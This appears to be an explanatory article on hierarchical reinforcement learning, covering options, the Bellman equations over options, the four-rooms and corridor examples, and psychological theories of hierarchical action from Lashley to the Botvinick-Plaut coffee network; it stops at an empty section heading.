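# Hierarchical reinforcement learning: problem-solving with sub-policies in people and machines

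## What reinforcement learning is and what hierarchy adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent makes decisions at more than one level. A higher level picks a sub-policy, such as "leave by the east door", and the sub-policy picks the individual moves, often many, before the higher level decides again. The idea comes partly from the view in psychology that people split large problems into familiar pieces, and partly from research on automated planning that goes back to the early 1970s.

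Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, illustrate decisions on very different time scales with a traveller considering a trip to a distant city. The traveller first decides whether the trip is worth the expense, then chooses between flying and driving, then calls a taxi. Calling the taxi means dialling digits, and dialling a digit means contracting muscles. Standard reinforcement learning represents only the shortest of these decisions.

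### States, rewards and values

In the standard setting, time is divided into steps. At each step the agent observes the state, a description of its situation, and chooses a primitive action, the smallest choice the environment allows. One step later it receives a reward, a single number, and enters a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$.

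Sutton and colleagues use the example of a grid of cells divided into four rooms, with doorways connecting each room to two others. The state is the cell the agent occupies, and the primitive actions are up, down, left and right. Each action moves the agent in the chosen direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. If a wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. One cell is the goal. Any move from that cell ends the episode with a reward of +1, and all other moves earn no reward.

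A Markov decision process describes a problem like this mathematically, using a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the expected reward $r(s,a)$ for taking that action in that state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The Markov property requires that what happens next depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. In the four rooms, the state only needs to record which cell the agent is in. If one of the walls had a locked door, the state would also have to record whether the agent is holding the key.

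The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$. Sutton and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9 in the four rooms, so a reward of 1 that arrives on the twentieth step counts for $0.9^{19}$, or about 0.135. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, and it makes reaching a reward sooner worth more. A textbook chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, has an exercise about a robot that gets +1 for escaping from a maze, zero at all other times, and no discount. The robot shows no improvement because every escape is worth exactly 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand.

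The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. Values obey the one-step Bellman equation, on which most of the field's learning methods rest:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s') \Big]$$

The inner sum averages the values of the possible next states $s'$, weighting each by its probability. Multiplying by $\gamma$ discounts that average by one step, and adding $r(s,a)$ includes the immediate reward. The outer sum averages over the actions the policy might choose. A state's value is therefore the expected reward on the next step plus the expected discounted value of the state that follows. The equation for the best possible policy replaces the outer average with a maximum over actions.

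An agent that does not know the values can start from guesses and repeatedly replace each guess with the right-hand side of the equation. Suppose the goal in the four rooms is a doorway with value 1, every other guess starts at 0, and the policy heads for that doorway. On the first sweep, the cell next to the doorway gets the value 0.9 × 2/3 × 1 = 0.6. On the second sweep, the cell behind it gets 0.9 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.36. A cell fifteen moves away stays at zero until the fifteenth sweep. This step-by-step spread of values back from the goal is a large part of why long tasks are difficult.

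### Why rare rewards make long tasks hard

The agent cannot learn from a reward it has never received, so it must first find one by chance. This difficulty is called the exploration problem. Before the first success, all the agent's estimates of future reward are zero, so it has no reason to prefer one move over another and moves at random. If exactly one sequence of twenty moves led to the reward, an agent choosing at random among four actions would find it about once in a trillion attempts. Most tasks are easier because many routes lead to the reward, but the odds still worsen with each additional step the agent must get right.

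Credit assignment, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961, is the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) separates it from exploration with a task in which the agent must pick up a key that later opens a door with a reward behind it. The agent first succeeds by luck, through exploration. It must then learn from that episode that picking up the key mattered, while most of the steps between key and door did not. Many methods use recency as a proxy for cause and give most of the credit to the last few actions before the reward, so in this task they give too little credit to picking up the key.

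The distinction between exploration and credit assignment helps researchers diagnose a failing agent. If the agent's experience already contains enough successes and it still does not improve, the problem is credit assignment rather than exploration. Pignatelli and colleagues regard the number of successes needed as a fundamental open question. They also object to treating delayed and sparse rewards as the same thing. A delayed reward may follow reliably from an action, but much later. When rewards are sparse, most actions make no difference to the outcome. Long tasks often have both problems, and a method that relieves one may not help with the other.

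Rewarding an agent for progress along the way can teach it to achieve the intermediate steps without completing the task. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and may find ways to capture them even if it loses the game. Hierarchy offers a way to reward intermediate steps without changing the reward for the task itself.

### Flat and hierarchical agents

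A flat agent has a single policy and picks a primitive action at every step. In the four rooms, it chooses up, down, left or right in each cell until it reaches the goal.

Sutton and colleagues also define eight sub-policies for the same grid, two per room, one for each doorway. In the upper-left room, "go to the east door" assigns each cell a move along a shortest path to the east doorway, while minimizing the risk of entering the other doorway. It stops once the agent leaves the room. Technically, an option is such a sub-policy together with the states where it may start and a rule for when it stops. A two-level agent has a high-level policy that picks a sub-policy based on the current state. The sub-policy issues primitive actions until it stops, and then the high-level policy picks again. To get from the upper-left room to a doorway of the lower-right room, a flat agent makes one decision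 per cell, while the two-level agent may need only two or three.

This should ease both difficulties of long tasks. An agent that picks doorways at random moves from room to room, while one that picks single moves at random spends much of its time near where it started. And if the Bellman equation treats a whole sub-policy as one action, value can travel back a room at a time instead of a cell at a time. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), describes the gain as a shorter effective horizon, with hundreds of primitive steps potentially reduced to a handful of high-level decisions.

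Sub-policies can also have their own rewards. "Go to the east door" can earn a subgoal reward for reaching the east door, whether or not the agent ever finds the goal. This reward is internal to the agent and separate from the environment's reward, so the high-level policy can still learn from success at the real task. In the chess case, a sub-policy for capturing pieces could be rewarded for captures while the high-level policy is still rewarded only for wins. If a subgoal is badly chosen, reaching it won't help with the real task, and the high-level policy can learn to stop calling that sub-policy.

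Hierarchy does not raise the best score an agent could reach. Sutton and colleagues note that an agent can ultimately do just as well with primitive actions as with options, so any benefit must come from reaching good behaviour sooner or reusing old behaviour. Hierarchy can even lower that score. If the goal moves from a doorway to the middle of a room, an agent that has only the eight doorway sub-policies cannot reliably reach it, because they all lead to doorways. The usual solution is to keep the primitive actions available alongside the sub-policies, though this gives the agent more choices to consider in each state. Klissarov and colleagues give the everyday example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which spares the agent a lot of motor learning but is not enough when a door sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle.

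A hierarchical agent, like a flat one, produces one primitive action per step, so the two can be hard to tell apart by their behaviour. A flat agent with an ordinary Markov policy chooses each action based only on the current state, while a hierarchical agent's choice also depends on the sub-policy in progress. For example, a robot arm halfway between table and shelf should do one thing if it is picking an object up and another if it is putting the object down, even though the arm is in the same position both times.

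### Abstraction over time and abstraction over states

Treating "go to the east door" as one decision is an example of temporal abstraction. It reduces the number of choices the agent makes but doesn't simplify the description of the world, because the sub-policy still depends on which cell the agent is in. State abstraction removes detail from that description, for example by recording only which room the agent is in, not which cell.

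In *Intelligent problem-solving as integrated hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Eppe, Gumbsch and colleagues (2022) use object handling to illustrate two kinds of abstraction. Transporting an object is an abstraction over time, made up of reaching and lifting. Treating a wine glass and a teapot as graspable containers is an abstraction over states, since it ignores nearly everything else about them.

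Options and state abstraction often appear together, because a high-level policy that chooses among doorways seems to need little more than which room the agent is in, but they carry different risks. Sutton and colleagues point out that an agent that plans with accurate models of its options is certain to achieve the value it planned for, even when a better plan exists outside its set of options. Planning over abstracted states generally has no such guarantee, even when the models are correct. In the four rooms, for example, cells in one room lie at different distances from the door, so a plan that lumps them together assigns them all one value, which is too high for some and too low for others.

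### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments for hierarchy often combine claims about learning speed, new tasks and people without separating them. Eppe and colleagues make all three in their opening paragraphs. They say that people and some other animals break hard problems into simpler ones they have already learned to solve. They credit this with the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without trial and error, then ask how to give robots the same ability. Each step in this reasoning could be wrong even if the others were right.

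The claim about speed is that a hierarchical agent masters a single task with less experience than a flat one. A fair test counts all the experience the agent uses, including what it needs to acquire the sub-policies. According to Klissarov and colleagues, a common pitfall is that discovering a problem's structure takes more data and computation than solving the problem without hierarchy.

The claim about new tasks is that sub-policies from earlier tasks help with later ones. This could be true even if hierarchy makes learning slower on any single task. Learning a general skill for opening doors might take more effort than it saves in one building, but save effort over twenty. Conversely, sub-policies that a designer has fitted closely to one floor plan may speed up learning there but be useless once the layout changes.

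Behavioural experiments and brain measurements can test whether people think hierarchically, but the results would not settle whether engineers should build agents that way. People may break problems up to cope with limits on memory and attention that machines do not have, and a hierarchical algorithm can work even if people do not think hierarchically.

### What counts as a new task

Generalisation, in the broadest sense, is good performance in situations the agent did not meet while learning. Reinforcement learning researchers traditionally meant new states within the same task, such as a grid cell the agent had never visited. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a more demanding sense, in which the agent is tested in different environments from those it trained in. One common measure is the generalisation gap, the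 average return in training environments minus the average return in test environments. The gap can mislead on its own, because a policy that acts at random does equally badly in both and has a gap of about zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking first at performance in the test environments.

Transfer is faster learning or better performance on a new task because of what the agent learned on earlier ones. Studies of transfer usually allow some further training on the new task. Few-shot problem-solving limits this training, and Eppe and colleagues set the limit at about five trials. Zero-shot problem-solving allows none, and in the version Kirk and colleagues study, the agent also gets no data from the test environments beforehand. Its policy can still use what it has observed so far in the current episode, so a zero-shot agent may look around before it acts.

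These labels describe how much practice an agent gets, but not how much the new task differs from the old ones. In the four rooms, moving the goal to another doorway leaves all eight sub-policies valid and changes only which ones the agent should choose, but moving the doorways breaks the sub-policies. Kirk and colleagues borrow more specific terms from research on language. Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts, as when an agent that has learned to stack blocks builds a new arrangement. Productivity is the ability to go beyond the lengths seen in training, as when the same agent builds a taller tower than any it practised on. A hierarchical agent should do best on tests of these two abilities, because the parts stay the same and only their order or number changes.

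## Hierarchy in psychological theories of problem-solving

Psychologists came to the idea of hierarchy through the narrower question of how people put actions in the right order. In the early twentieth century, American behaviourists such as John Watson answered that behaviour is a chain of reflexes, in which each movement produces a sensation that triggers the next movement. In 1951 Karl Lashley, a neurophysiologist at Harvard, argued that such chains could not explain what people do.

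### Lashley's case against reflex chains

Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues (2007), in *The problem of serial order in behavior*, divide Lashley's evidence into three lines. First, people can still move when sensory feedback from their movements is interrupted. Second, some sequences run too fast for feedback to drive them. *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* gives the examples of typing and playing a musical instrument, where the gap between two keystrokes or notes is often shorter than the time feedback would need. Third, mistakes such as saying a word too early suggest that people prepare later actions in advance.

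Lashley also pointed out that one action can lead to many others. The action a person has just finished is therefore an ambiguous cue for the next one, as *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (Botvinick and Plaut, 2004) puts the argument. Someone who has picked up a spoon might stir, scoop sugar or put the spoon away. Lashley's own example was a sentence containing the sound "right" six times, spelled as "wright", "right", "rite" and "write". A listener can tell which word is meant only from the rest of the sentence. He concluded that people must have a wider representation of the sequence, which later psychologists called a schema.

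Rosenbaum and colleagues list later evidence that plans have nested parts. People take longer to begin a sequence when it has more elements. Speakers who swap two words by mistake usually swap a noun with a noun or a verb with a verb. People also learn the series 123, 234, 345 easily, because a short rule generates it, but struggle with random triplets.

Lashley's original arguments show only that a person needs some record of where they are in a sequence, and a hierarchy is not the only way to keep one.

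### The test-operate-test-exit loop

In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) replaced the reflex, which has a trigger but no standard of success, with a unit called the test-operate-test-exit loop. A person tests whether the situation is as it should be. If it isn't, they act and test again, and they exit the loop once the test succeeds.

The "operate" step can contain further loops, which makes the scheme hierarchical. Suppose a nail sticks out of a board and will need two blows:

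1. The outer loop tests whether the nail is flush with the board. It is not, so hammering begins.
2. An inner loop tests whether the hammer is up. It is not, so the arm lifts it. The test now succeeds and this loop exits.
3. Another inner loop tests whether the hammer has struck the nail. It has not, so the arm swings. The test succeeds and this loop exits too.
4. The outer loop tests the nail again. It still sticks out, so both inner loops run a second time.
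5. After the second blow the nail is flush, and the outer loop exits.

The plan doesn't fix the number of blows, so it works in both soft and hard wood. Like an option, each inner loop has a way of acting and a rule for stopping. But the scheme doesn't explain how a person facing an unfamiliar problem knows which operation to try.

### How means-ends analysis creates subgoals

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed means-ends analysis, which they and the programmer J. C. Shaw built into a computer program called the General Problem Solver in the late 1950s. The solver compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference between them and looks for an action that reduces it. If the solver cannot take that action yet, it makes whatever the action requires a subgoal and applies the same procedure to it.

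Botvinick and Weinstein (2014) give an everyday example of planning from ends to means in *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*. Someone wants dinner at a cash-only restaurant but has an empty wallet. If they are at home with a bank card and a working car, means-ends analysis could run like this.

The goal requires being at the restaurant with cash, so the solver's current state differs from it in money and place. The solver deals with money first. Withdrawing cash would remove that difference, but it requires being at a cash machine, so "be at the cash machine" becomes a subgoal. The solver is at home, and driving reduces differences of place. The car works, so the solver can drive to the machine and withdraw the money. The solver then compares the new state with the goal, finds that only the place still differs, and drives to the restaurant. The cash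 machine was not part of the original problem, and being there became a subgoal because withdrawing cash had an unmet requirement.

Botvinick and Weinstein point out that backward planning is easier for someone who knows the outcomes of whole activities. A person who knows that going to the cash machine ends with money in the wallet can add the trip to a plan without imagining each turn of the steering wheel.

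The order of the subgoals matters. A solver that started with the difference in location would drive to the restaurant, discover that it had no cash and have to drive away again. Ranking the differences can prevent this, but some puzzles can only be solved by temporarily undoing earlier progress, and a solver that accepts only steps towards the goal will get stuck on them. Means-ends analysis therefore works best when achieving one subgoal interferes little with the others.

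### Simon's watchmakers and nearly decomposable systems

Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gave a general reason to expect hierarchy in complex things and illustrated it with two imaginary watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit and joins ten larger units into a watch, so an interruption undoes only the unit he is assembling.

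Suppose the chance of an interruption while either man adds a part is $p = 0.01$. Tempus finishes a watch without interruption with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 44 times in a million attempts by Simon's figures. Hora finishes a ten-part unit with probability $0.99^{10}$, about nine times in ten. Hora has to complete 111 units per watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly and loses about 20 times as much work at each interruption. Simon combines these figures into a rough estimate:

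$$\frac{1}{111} \times 20 \times 20{,}000 \approx 4{,}000$$

Tempus therefore takes about 4,000 times as long. An exact count gives a smaller number. The expected number of parts a watchmaker must handle to complete an assembly of $n$ parts is

$$E(n) = \frac{(1-p)^{-n} - 1}{p}$$

To finish a watch, Tempus must place about 2.3 million parts on average. Hora must place about 10.6 per subassembly, or roughly 1,170 for the whole watch, so Tempus places about 2,000 times as many. Tempus's work grows exponentially with the number of parts in the watch, while Hora's grows roughly in proportion to it.

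Simon applied the same reasoning to problem-solving, where a partial result acts like a stable unit if the solver can recognise it as progress. He imagined a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A blind search would try half of the $100^{10}$ combinations on average, or fifty billion billion. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the search takes about 500 tries. The clicks act as subgoal rewards, since the searcher learns from them that one part is finished before the whole task succeeds.

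This works only if each dial can be set without disturbing the others. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in a few hours, while the rooms take days to reach a common temperature. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently. In the long run, the others affect it only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough.

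Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of temperature difference between them. If a table of these rates lists the cubicles room by room, the large numbers fall in square blocks along the diagonal. Every number outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small bound $\varepsilon$.

Simon argued that systems like this are common in nature because they can form quickly from stable parts. But a particular problem may not have this structure. If the safe clicked only when all ten dials were correct, working on one dial at a time would not help. Hora also starts with a good way to divide the watch, while a learner would have to discover which parts belong together.

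Simon defined a hierarchy as a system of parts within parts, and did not require that any part control another. His argument can therefore explain why problems divide into subproblems without implying that the mind has a separate controller for each level.

### Crows that use one tool to get another

*Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* notes that Lashley's critique had less influence on animal research because he took his examples from people. Supporters of hierarchical reinforcement learning now cite animals too. *Hierarchical principles of embodied reinforcement learning* (Eppe, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2020) opens with a task that Gruber and colleagues (2019) gave to New Caledonian crows. The bird picks up a stick, uses it to pull a stone out of a tube, and then uses the stone to work a mechanism that releases food.

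According to Eppe and colleagues, the crow solved this arrangement after a brief inspection, although it had never done so before. They take this as a sign that it used abstract mental representations to plan ahead. A simpler explanation is that each object prompts a familiar response, so the crow goes to the tube when it sees the stick and to the mechanism when it sees the stone. Gruber and colleagues guarded against this by adding useless alternatives and arranging the stages so that a crow could not see one from another. To choose correctly, the crow had to remember something about what it could not see.

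Eppe and colleagues say that the crow had already used sticks on related problems, so only the combination was new. The result is good evidence that the crow recombined known skills and kept a later stage in mind, but it does not show how its brain organises those skills. A single memory that tracks the stick, the stone and the food could produce the same three steps as a high-level plan that calls three sub-policies.

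### Making coffee without a hierarchy of schemas

Botvinick and Plaut raised the same doubt about theories of human action. The leading model in 2004 was Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice's, published in 2000. It represented coffee-making as a hierarchy of units, with simple actions such as picking something up at the bottom and larger parts of the task above them. Active units at one level excited the units below.

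Botvinick and Plaut objected that researchers usually built such hierarchies by hand. The two earlier models that did learn had to be given the boundaries of each subsequence in advance, although people often need to know the sequence before they can find those boundaries. Cooper and Shallice's model also delayed each action until the preceding ones were complete, but they did not specify a mechanism for this. The model needed different kinds of disruption to produce omissions and repetitions.

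Behaviour that changes with context raised another problem. A waiter might have three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls in their coffee. A single unit for "add sugar" cannot represent the differences between the orders, while a separate unit for each order does not capture how much the routines have in common.

Botvinick and Plaut's alternative was a recurrent neural network, meaning a network whose internal activity at one step feeds into the next. Its 50 internal units followed the rule

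$$h_t = \sigma(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ describes the object in view and the object in hand, $h_t$ is the activity of the internal units, $W$ and $U$ are weights that the network learns, and $\sigma$ maps each unit's total input to a value between 0 and 1. The term $U h_{t-1}$ carries information from earlier steps. An output layer then selected one of 19 actions, such as "pour", "stir" or "look at the spoon", and no unit stood for a larger task such as "add sugar" or "make coffee".

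The network learned four versions of making coffee and two of making tea. The coffee versions varied in whether sugar came before cream and whether the sugar came from a bowl or a packet. One version took 37 steps. At every step in training, the network produced an action, and the learning procedure adjusted the weights to bring its output closer to the correct action. Botvinick and Plaut also included 267 single-step training examples of what a person could plausibly do with the objects in each situation.

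The trained network then acted in a simulated kitchen without correction. In 100 runs it was first instructed to make coffee, in 100 to make tea, and in 100 it received no instruction. The instruction disappeared after the first step, so the network had to keep track of the task in its internal activity. Each of the 300 runs exactly matched one of the training sequences. Without an instruction, the network made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times.

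To find out how the network kept track of which drink it was making, Botvinick and Plaut compared its internal activity while it added sugar from a packet to tea and to coffee. The objects and actions were identical in both tasks, so nothing visible distinguished them during this step. The network's activity followed paths of similar shape but slightly apart, and this offset preserved the information about which task it was doing. After retraining, the network also handled the waiter's three orders without errors, using very similar activity for the steps the orders shared.

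Adding noise to the network's recurrent connections produced mistakes like everyday slips and those of patients with apraxia, a disorder of skilled action. The theory also predicted that the effect of an interruption would depend on where in a subtask it fell. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) confirmed this by frequently interrupting people as they repeatedly made coffee. This result supports the theory more strongly than the error-free runs, which show only that the network could reproduce what it had learned.

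### Cooper and Shallice's reply

Botvinick and Plaut argued that schemas and goals are by-products of routine behaviour and do not cause it. Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, rejected this view after comparing Botvinick and Plaut's network with their own model. They argued that flexible action requires explicit schemas and goals that help control what a person does.

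Goals matter most when circumstances depart from the routine. Suppose someone else has already added the cream. A person running a test-operate-test-exit loop checks the coffee, sees that it is light and moves on. The network has no separate goal to compare with the cup, so its response depends on how its training generalizes to an unfamiliar situation. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* identifies two major faults in the network, its lack of goal-directedness and its implausible way of learning, and proposes reinforcement learning as a remedy for both. In two experiments in *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, people readily adapted routine procedures to changed circumstances, which suggests that they use more than learned associations between steps.

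Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken superficial details of the implementation for fundamental problems with the theory. This is a fair defence of recurrent networks in general, since a different network could receive goals as input or learn in another way. But it does not show that the 2004 network, which Botvinick and Plaut designed for routine tasks, can explain flexible problem-solving. Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal (2009), in *A connectionist approach to modelling the flexible control of routine activities*, took a middle position, with a recurrent network that learns routines and also connects to a system for deliberate control.

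The coffee result has limited implications for reinforcement learning because the network was given the correct action at every step during training. It never had to find a rare reward or work out which of 37 actions had led to it. The result shows that an agent can perform a nested task without a built-in hierarchy, but not whether hierarchy would help an agent discover that task by trial and error.

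### Hierarchy in behaviour and in the mechanism

Behaviour is hierarchical if it divides naturally into parts within parts, as coffee-making divides into adding sugar, adding cream and drinking. A mechanism is hierarchical if it has separate components for those levels and the higher ones control the lower ones. The coffee network produced hierarchical behaviour without a hierarchical mechanism, because the same 50 units carried information about the current step, the subtask and the whole task.

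Watching a skilled person make coffee therefore cannot show whether they use a hierarchical or a flat mechanism. Experiments can provide better evidence by changing the goal partway through, interrupting the task at chosen moments or looking for brain activity when a person reaches a subgoal. But a result counts against a flat mechanism only if a flat network with memory would have behaved differently.

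The two positions may also apply to different situations. A person who has made coffee many times might rely on something like the recurrent network, but plan with explicit subgoals in an unfamiliar kitchen. Botvinick himself later argued, with Weinstein, that planning with options could let people handle a much wider range of problems.

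## Options: sub-policies treated as single actions

Someone can plan a trip to the cash machine without imagining each turn of the steering wheel, but they still have to know where the trip ends, how long it takes and what it costs. Sutton and colleagues introduced the option as a way to express this in reinforcement learning. The survey by Klissarov and colleagues still uses essentially the same definition.

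### The three parts of an option

An option $o$ is a triple $\langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$:

- The initiation set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each primitive action while the option runs.
- The termination function $\beta(s)$ gives the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives in state $s$.

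Once the agent has started an option, it draws an action from $\pi$ and the environment moves to a new state $s'$. The option then stops with probability $\beta(s')$. Otherwise, the agent draws its next action from $\pi$. When the option stops, the agent uses the high-level policy $\mu(o \mid s)$ to choose a new option from those whose initiation sets include the current state.

Sutton and colleagues give the example of a robot that docks with its battery charger. The initiation set could contain only the places from which the robot can see the charger, so the docking policy doesn't have to cover the rest of the building. In the four rooms, "go to the east door" may start anywhere in its room or in the room's other doorway. The option's termination function is 0 inside the room and 1 everywhere else.

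A primitive action is also an option, one that can start wherever the action is available, always picks that action and has $\beta = 1$ in every state. The high-level policy can therefore choose between primitive actions and long sub-policies using the same mathematics.

Because $\beta$ depends only on the current state, an option defined this way cannot have a time limit of, say, ten steps. Sutton and colleagues also allow a broader class, semi-Markov options, which can have time limits because their actions and stopping may depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

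### How options differ from macro-actions and subgoals

A macro-action is a fixed list of primitive actions, such as "right, right, right, up", that the agent carries out without checking where it is. In a deterministic world a macro-action can do the same job as an option, but in the four rooms each move goes in the chosen direction only two times in three. The probability that six moves in a row all go as intended is $(2/3)^6$, or about 9%. An option's policy chooses each move based on the current cell, so after a slip the agent heads for the door from its new cell.

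A subgoal specifies where to end up but not how to get there. One doorway can be the subgoal of several options, such as one that takes the shortest path and another that avoids the stairs. An option may also have no subgoal, as with "follow the wall for ten steps".

Sutton and colleagues define an option's subgoal by assigning a number $g(s)$ to each state where the option may end. For "go to the east door", $g$ is 1 at the east doorway and 0 at every other exit. The agent then learns the option's policy as a separate reinforcement learning problem, maximising the rewards along the way plus the value of $g$ at the end. When they let an agent wander at random through the four rooms, it learned accurate values for its doorway subgoals. They supplied the subgoals themselves and left open how an agent would find its own.

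### The Bellman equation over options

Suppose the agent starts option $o$ in state $s$ at step $t$, and the option runs for $k$ steps. The return splits into the part earned while the option runs and the part earned afterwards:

$$G_t = \big(r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k}\big) + \gamma^k G_{t+k}$$

Both the duration $k$ and the end state may vary from one run to the next, so planning requires averages. The average of the first part is the option's expected reward:

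$$r(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k}\big]$$

For the second part, the agent needs to know where the option is likely to end and how much discounting will have built up by then. One quantity combines them:

$$P(s' \mid s,o) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr(o \text{ ends in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps})$$

If an option always ends at the east door, taking two steps half the time and four steps otherwise, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the value of $P(s' \mid s,o)$ for the east door is $0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.656$, or about 0.73. This is 0.27 less than 1 because $P$ includes discounting for the delay. Together, $r(s,o)$ and $P(s' \mid s,o)$ form the option's model.

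Averaging the split return over the options that the high-level policy might choose gives the Bellman equation over options:

$$V^\mu(s) = \sum_o \mu(o \mid s)\Big[\, r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,o)\, V^\mu(s') \Big]$$

This equation has the same form as the one-step equation, except that $\gamma$ does not appear separately because $P$ already contains it. If every option lasts one step, the two equations are identical. Replacing the average over options with a maximum gives the equation for the best policy that uses only the available options.

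Sutton and colleagues prove that a Markov decision process with a fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process, a decision problem whose actions take varying amounts of time. Mathematicians had already shown that standard planning methods converge for such problems, so these methods also converge when used with options.

The model must cover the whole range of an option's end states, not just their average. If an option ends at the east door half the time and at the south door otherwise, its average end position is between the doors, possibly inside a wall. Klissarov and colleagues explain that planning from average end states is safe only if values are a linear function of the state description. Otherwise the error grows with each option added to the plan. But a plan made of options needs fewer predictions than one made of single steps, so errors in a learned model have fewer chances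 to build up.

### A corridor of twelve steps

A corridor has 13 cells, numbered 0 to 12. The agent starts in cell 0, each move takes it one cell to the right, and the move into cell 12 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward comes on the twelfth move, so the value of cell 0 is $0.9^{11}$, or about 0.314.

A flat planner begins with a guess of 0 for every cell. On each sweep it updates all the cells using the values from the previous sweep. Cell 11 has the value 1 after the first sweep, and cell 10 has the value 0.9 after the second. The start gets its value of 0.314 on the twelfth sweep.

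Now give the planner two options of six steps each. "First half" runs from cell 0 to cell 6, and "second half" runs from cell 6 to the goal. Their models are:

- First half, from cell 0: the expected reward is 0, and $P(6 \mid 0, o) = 0.9^6 \approx 0.531$.
- Second half, from cell 6: the expected reward is $0.9^5 \approx 0.590$. The episode then ends, so there is no later value to add.

The first sweep gives cell 6 the value 0.590, and the second gives the start $0.531 \times 0.590 \approx 0.314$. The options produce the same answer in two sweeps instead of twelve.

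The count of two assumes that the planner already has the models. Computing them cell by cell would take six sweeps for both options at once, making eight in total. The options are more useful when several tasks share them, since $P$ stays valid when the reward moves. A flat planner would need only one sweep if it updated the cells backwards from the goal and used each new value immediately. That order is obvious in a corridor but much harder to find in a large problem with branching paths and random slips.

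The four rooms show the same effect in two dimensions. With the goal in a doorway and only the eight doorway options available, Sutton and colleagues' planner had a complete and optimal policy after two sweeps. When the researchers moved the goal to the middle of a room and added the primitive actions, values spread cell by cell until they reached a doorway, then room by room. The planner had close estimates for the whole grid by the fourth sweep, whereas primitive actions alone would have reached only the cells within three steps of the goal.

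Options can also slow planning when the initial value estimates are too high, as Hauskrecht and co-authors showed in work that Sutton and colleagues cite. Each sweep keeps the value of the best-looking choice, so an inflated estimate falls only when every choice looks worse, and each added option is one more choice that can keep it high.

### Learning while an option is still running

An agent without models can learn the value $Q(s,o)$ of starting option $o$ in state $s$ from experience. The simplest method waits for the option to stop in some state $s'$ after $k$ steps, adds up the discounted reward $r$ collected on the way, and moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ towards the new evidence:

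$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\Big[\, r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o) \Big]$$

This gives one lesson per completed option. A trip down the corridor yields two lessons, although the agent has made twelve moves.

Intra-option learning uses the moves in between. If an option's behaviour depends only on the current state, then an agent passing through cell 3 on the way to cell 6 is behaving exactly as if it had started the option in cell 3. It can therefore learn from every step:

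$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\big[\, r + \gamma\, U(s',o) - Q(s,o) \big]$$

$$U(s',o) = (1-\beta(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta(s') \max_{o'} Q(s',o')$$

Here $r$ is the reward for a single step. $U$ is the value of arriving in $s'$ with the option still running. The option continues with probability $1-\beta(s')$; otherwise, the agent picks the best option available.

The agent can apply this update to every option that would have chosen the same action, including options it is not running. If both doorway options in a room would move right from a certain cell, one move to the right teaches the agent about both. Sutton and colleagues tested this with an agent that chose only random single moves and never ran a doorway option. Its estimates of those options' values still approached the correct values. In another experiment, an agent also learned the options' models significantly faster with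 intra-option updates than by waiting for each option to end.

The one-step update again passes value back only one cell at a time. An agent can avoid this by waiting until the option ends and then treating each state along the way as a separate starting point, so a six-step option gives six long-range updates. Neither method works for options with time limits, because what such an option does in a cell depends on when it started.

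### Interrupting an option

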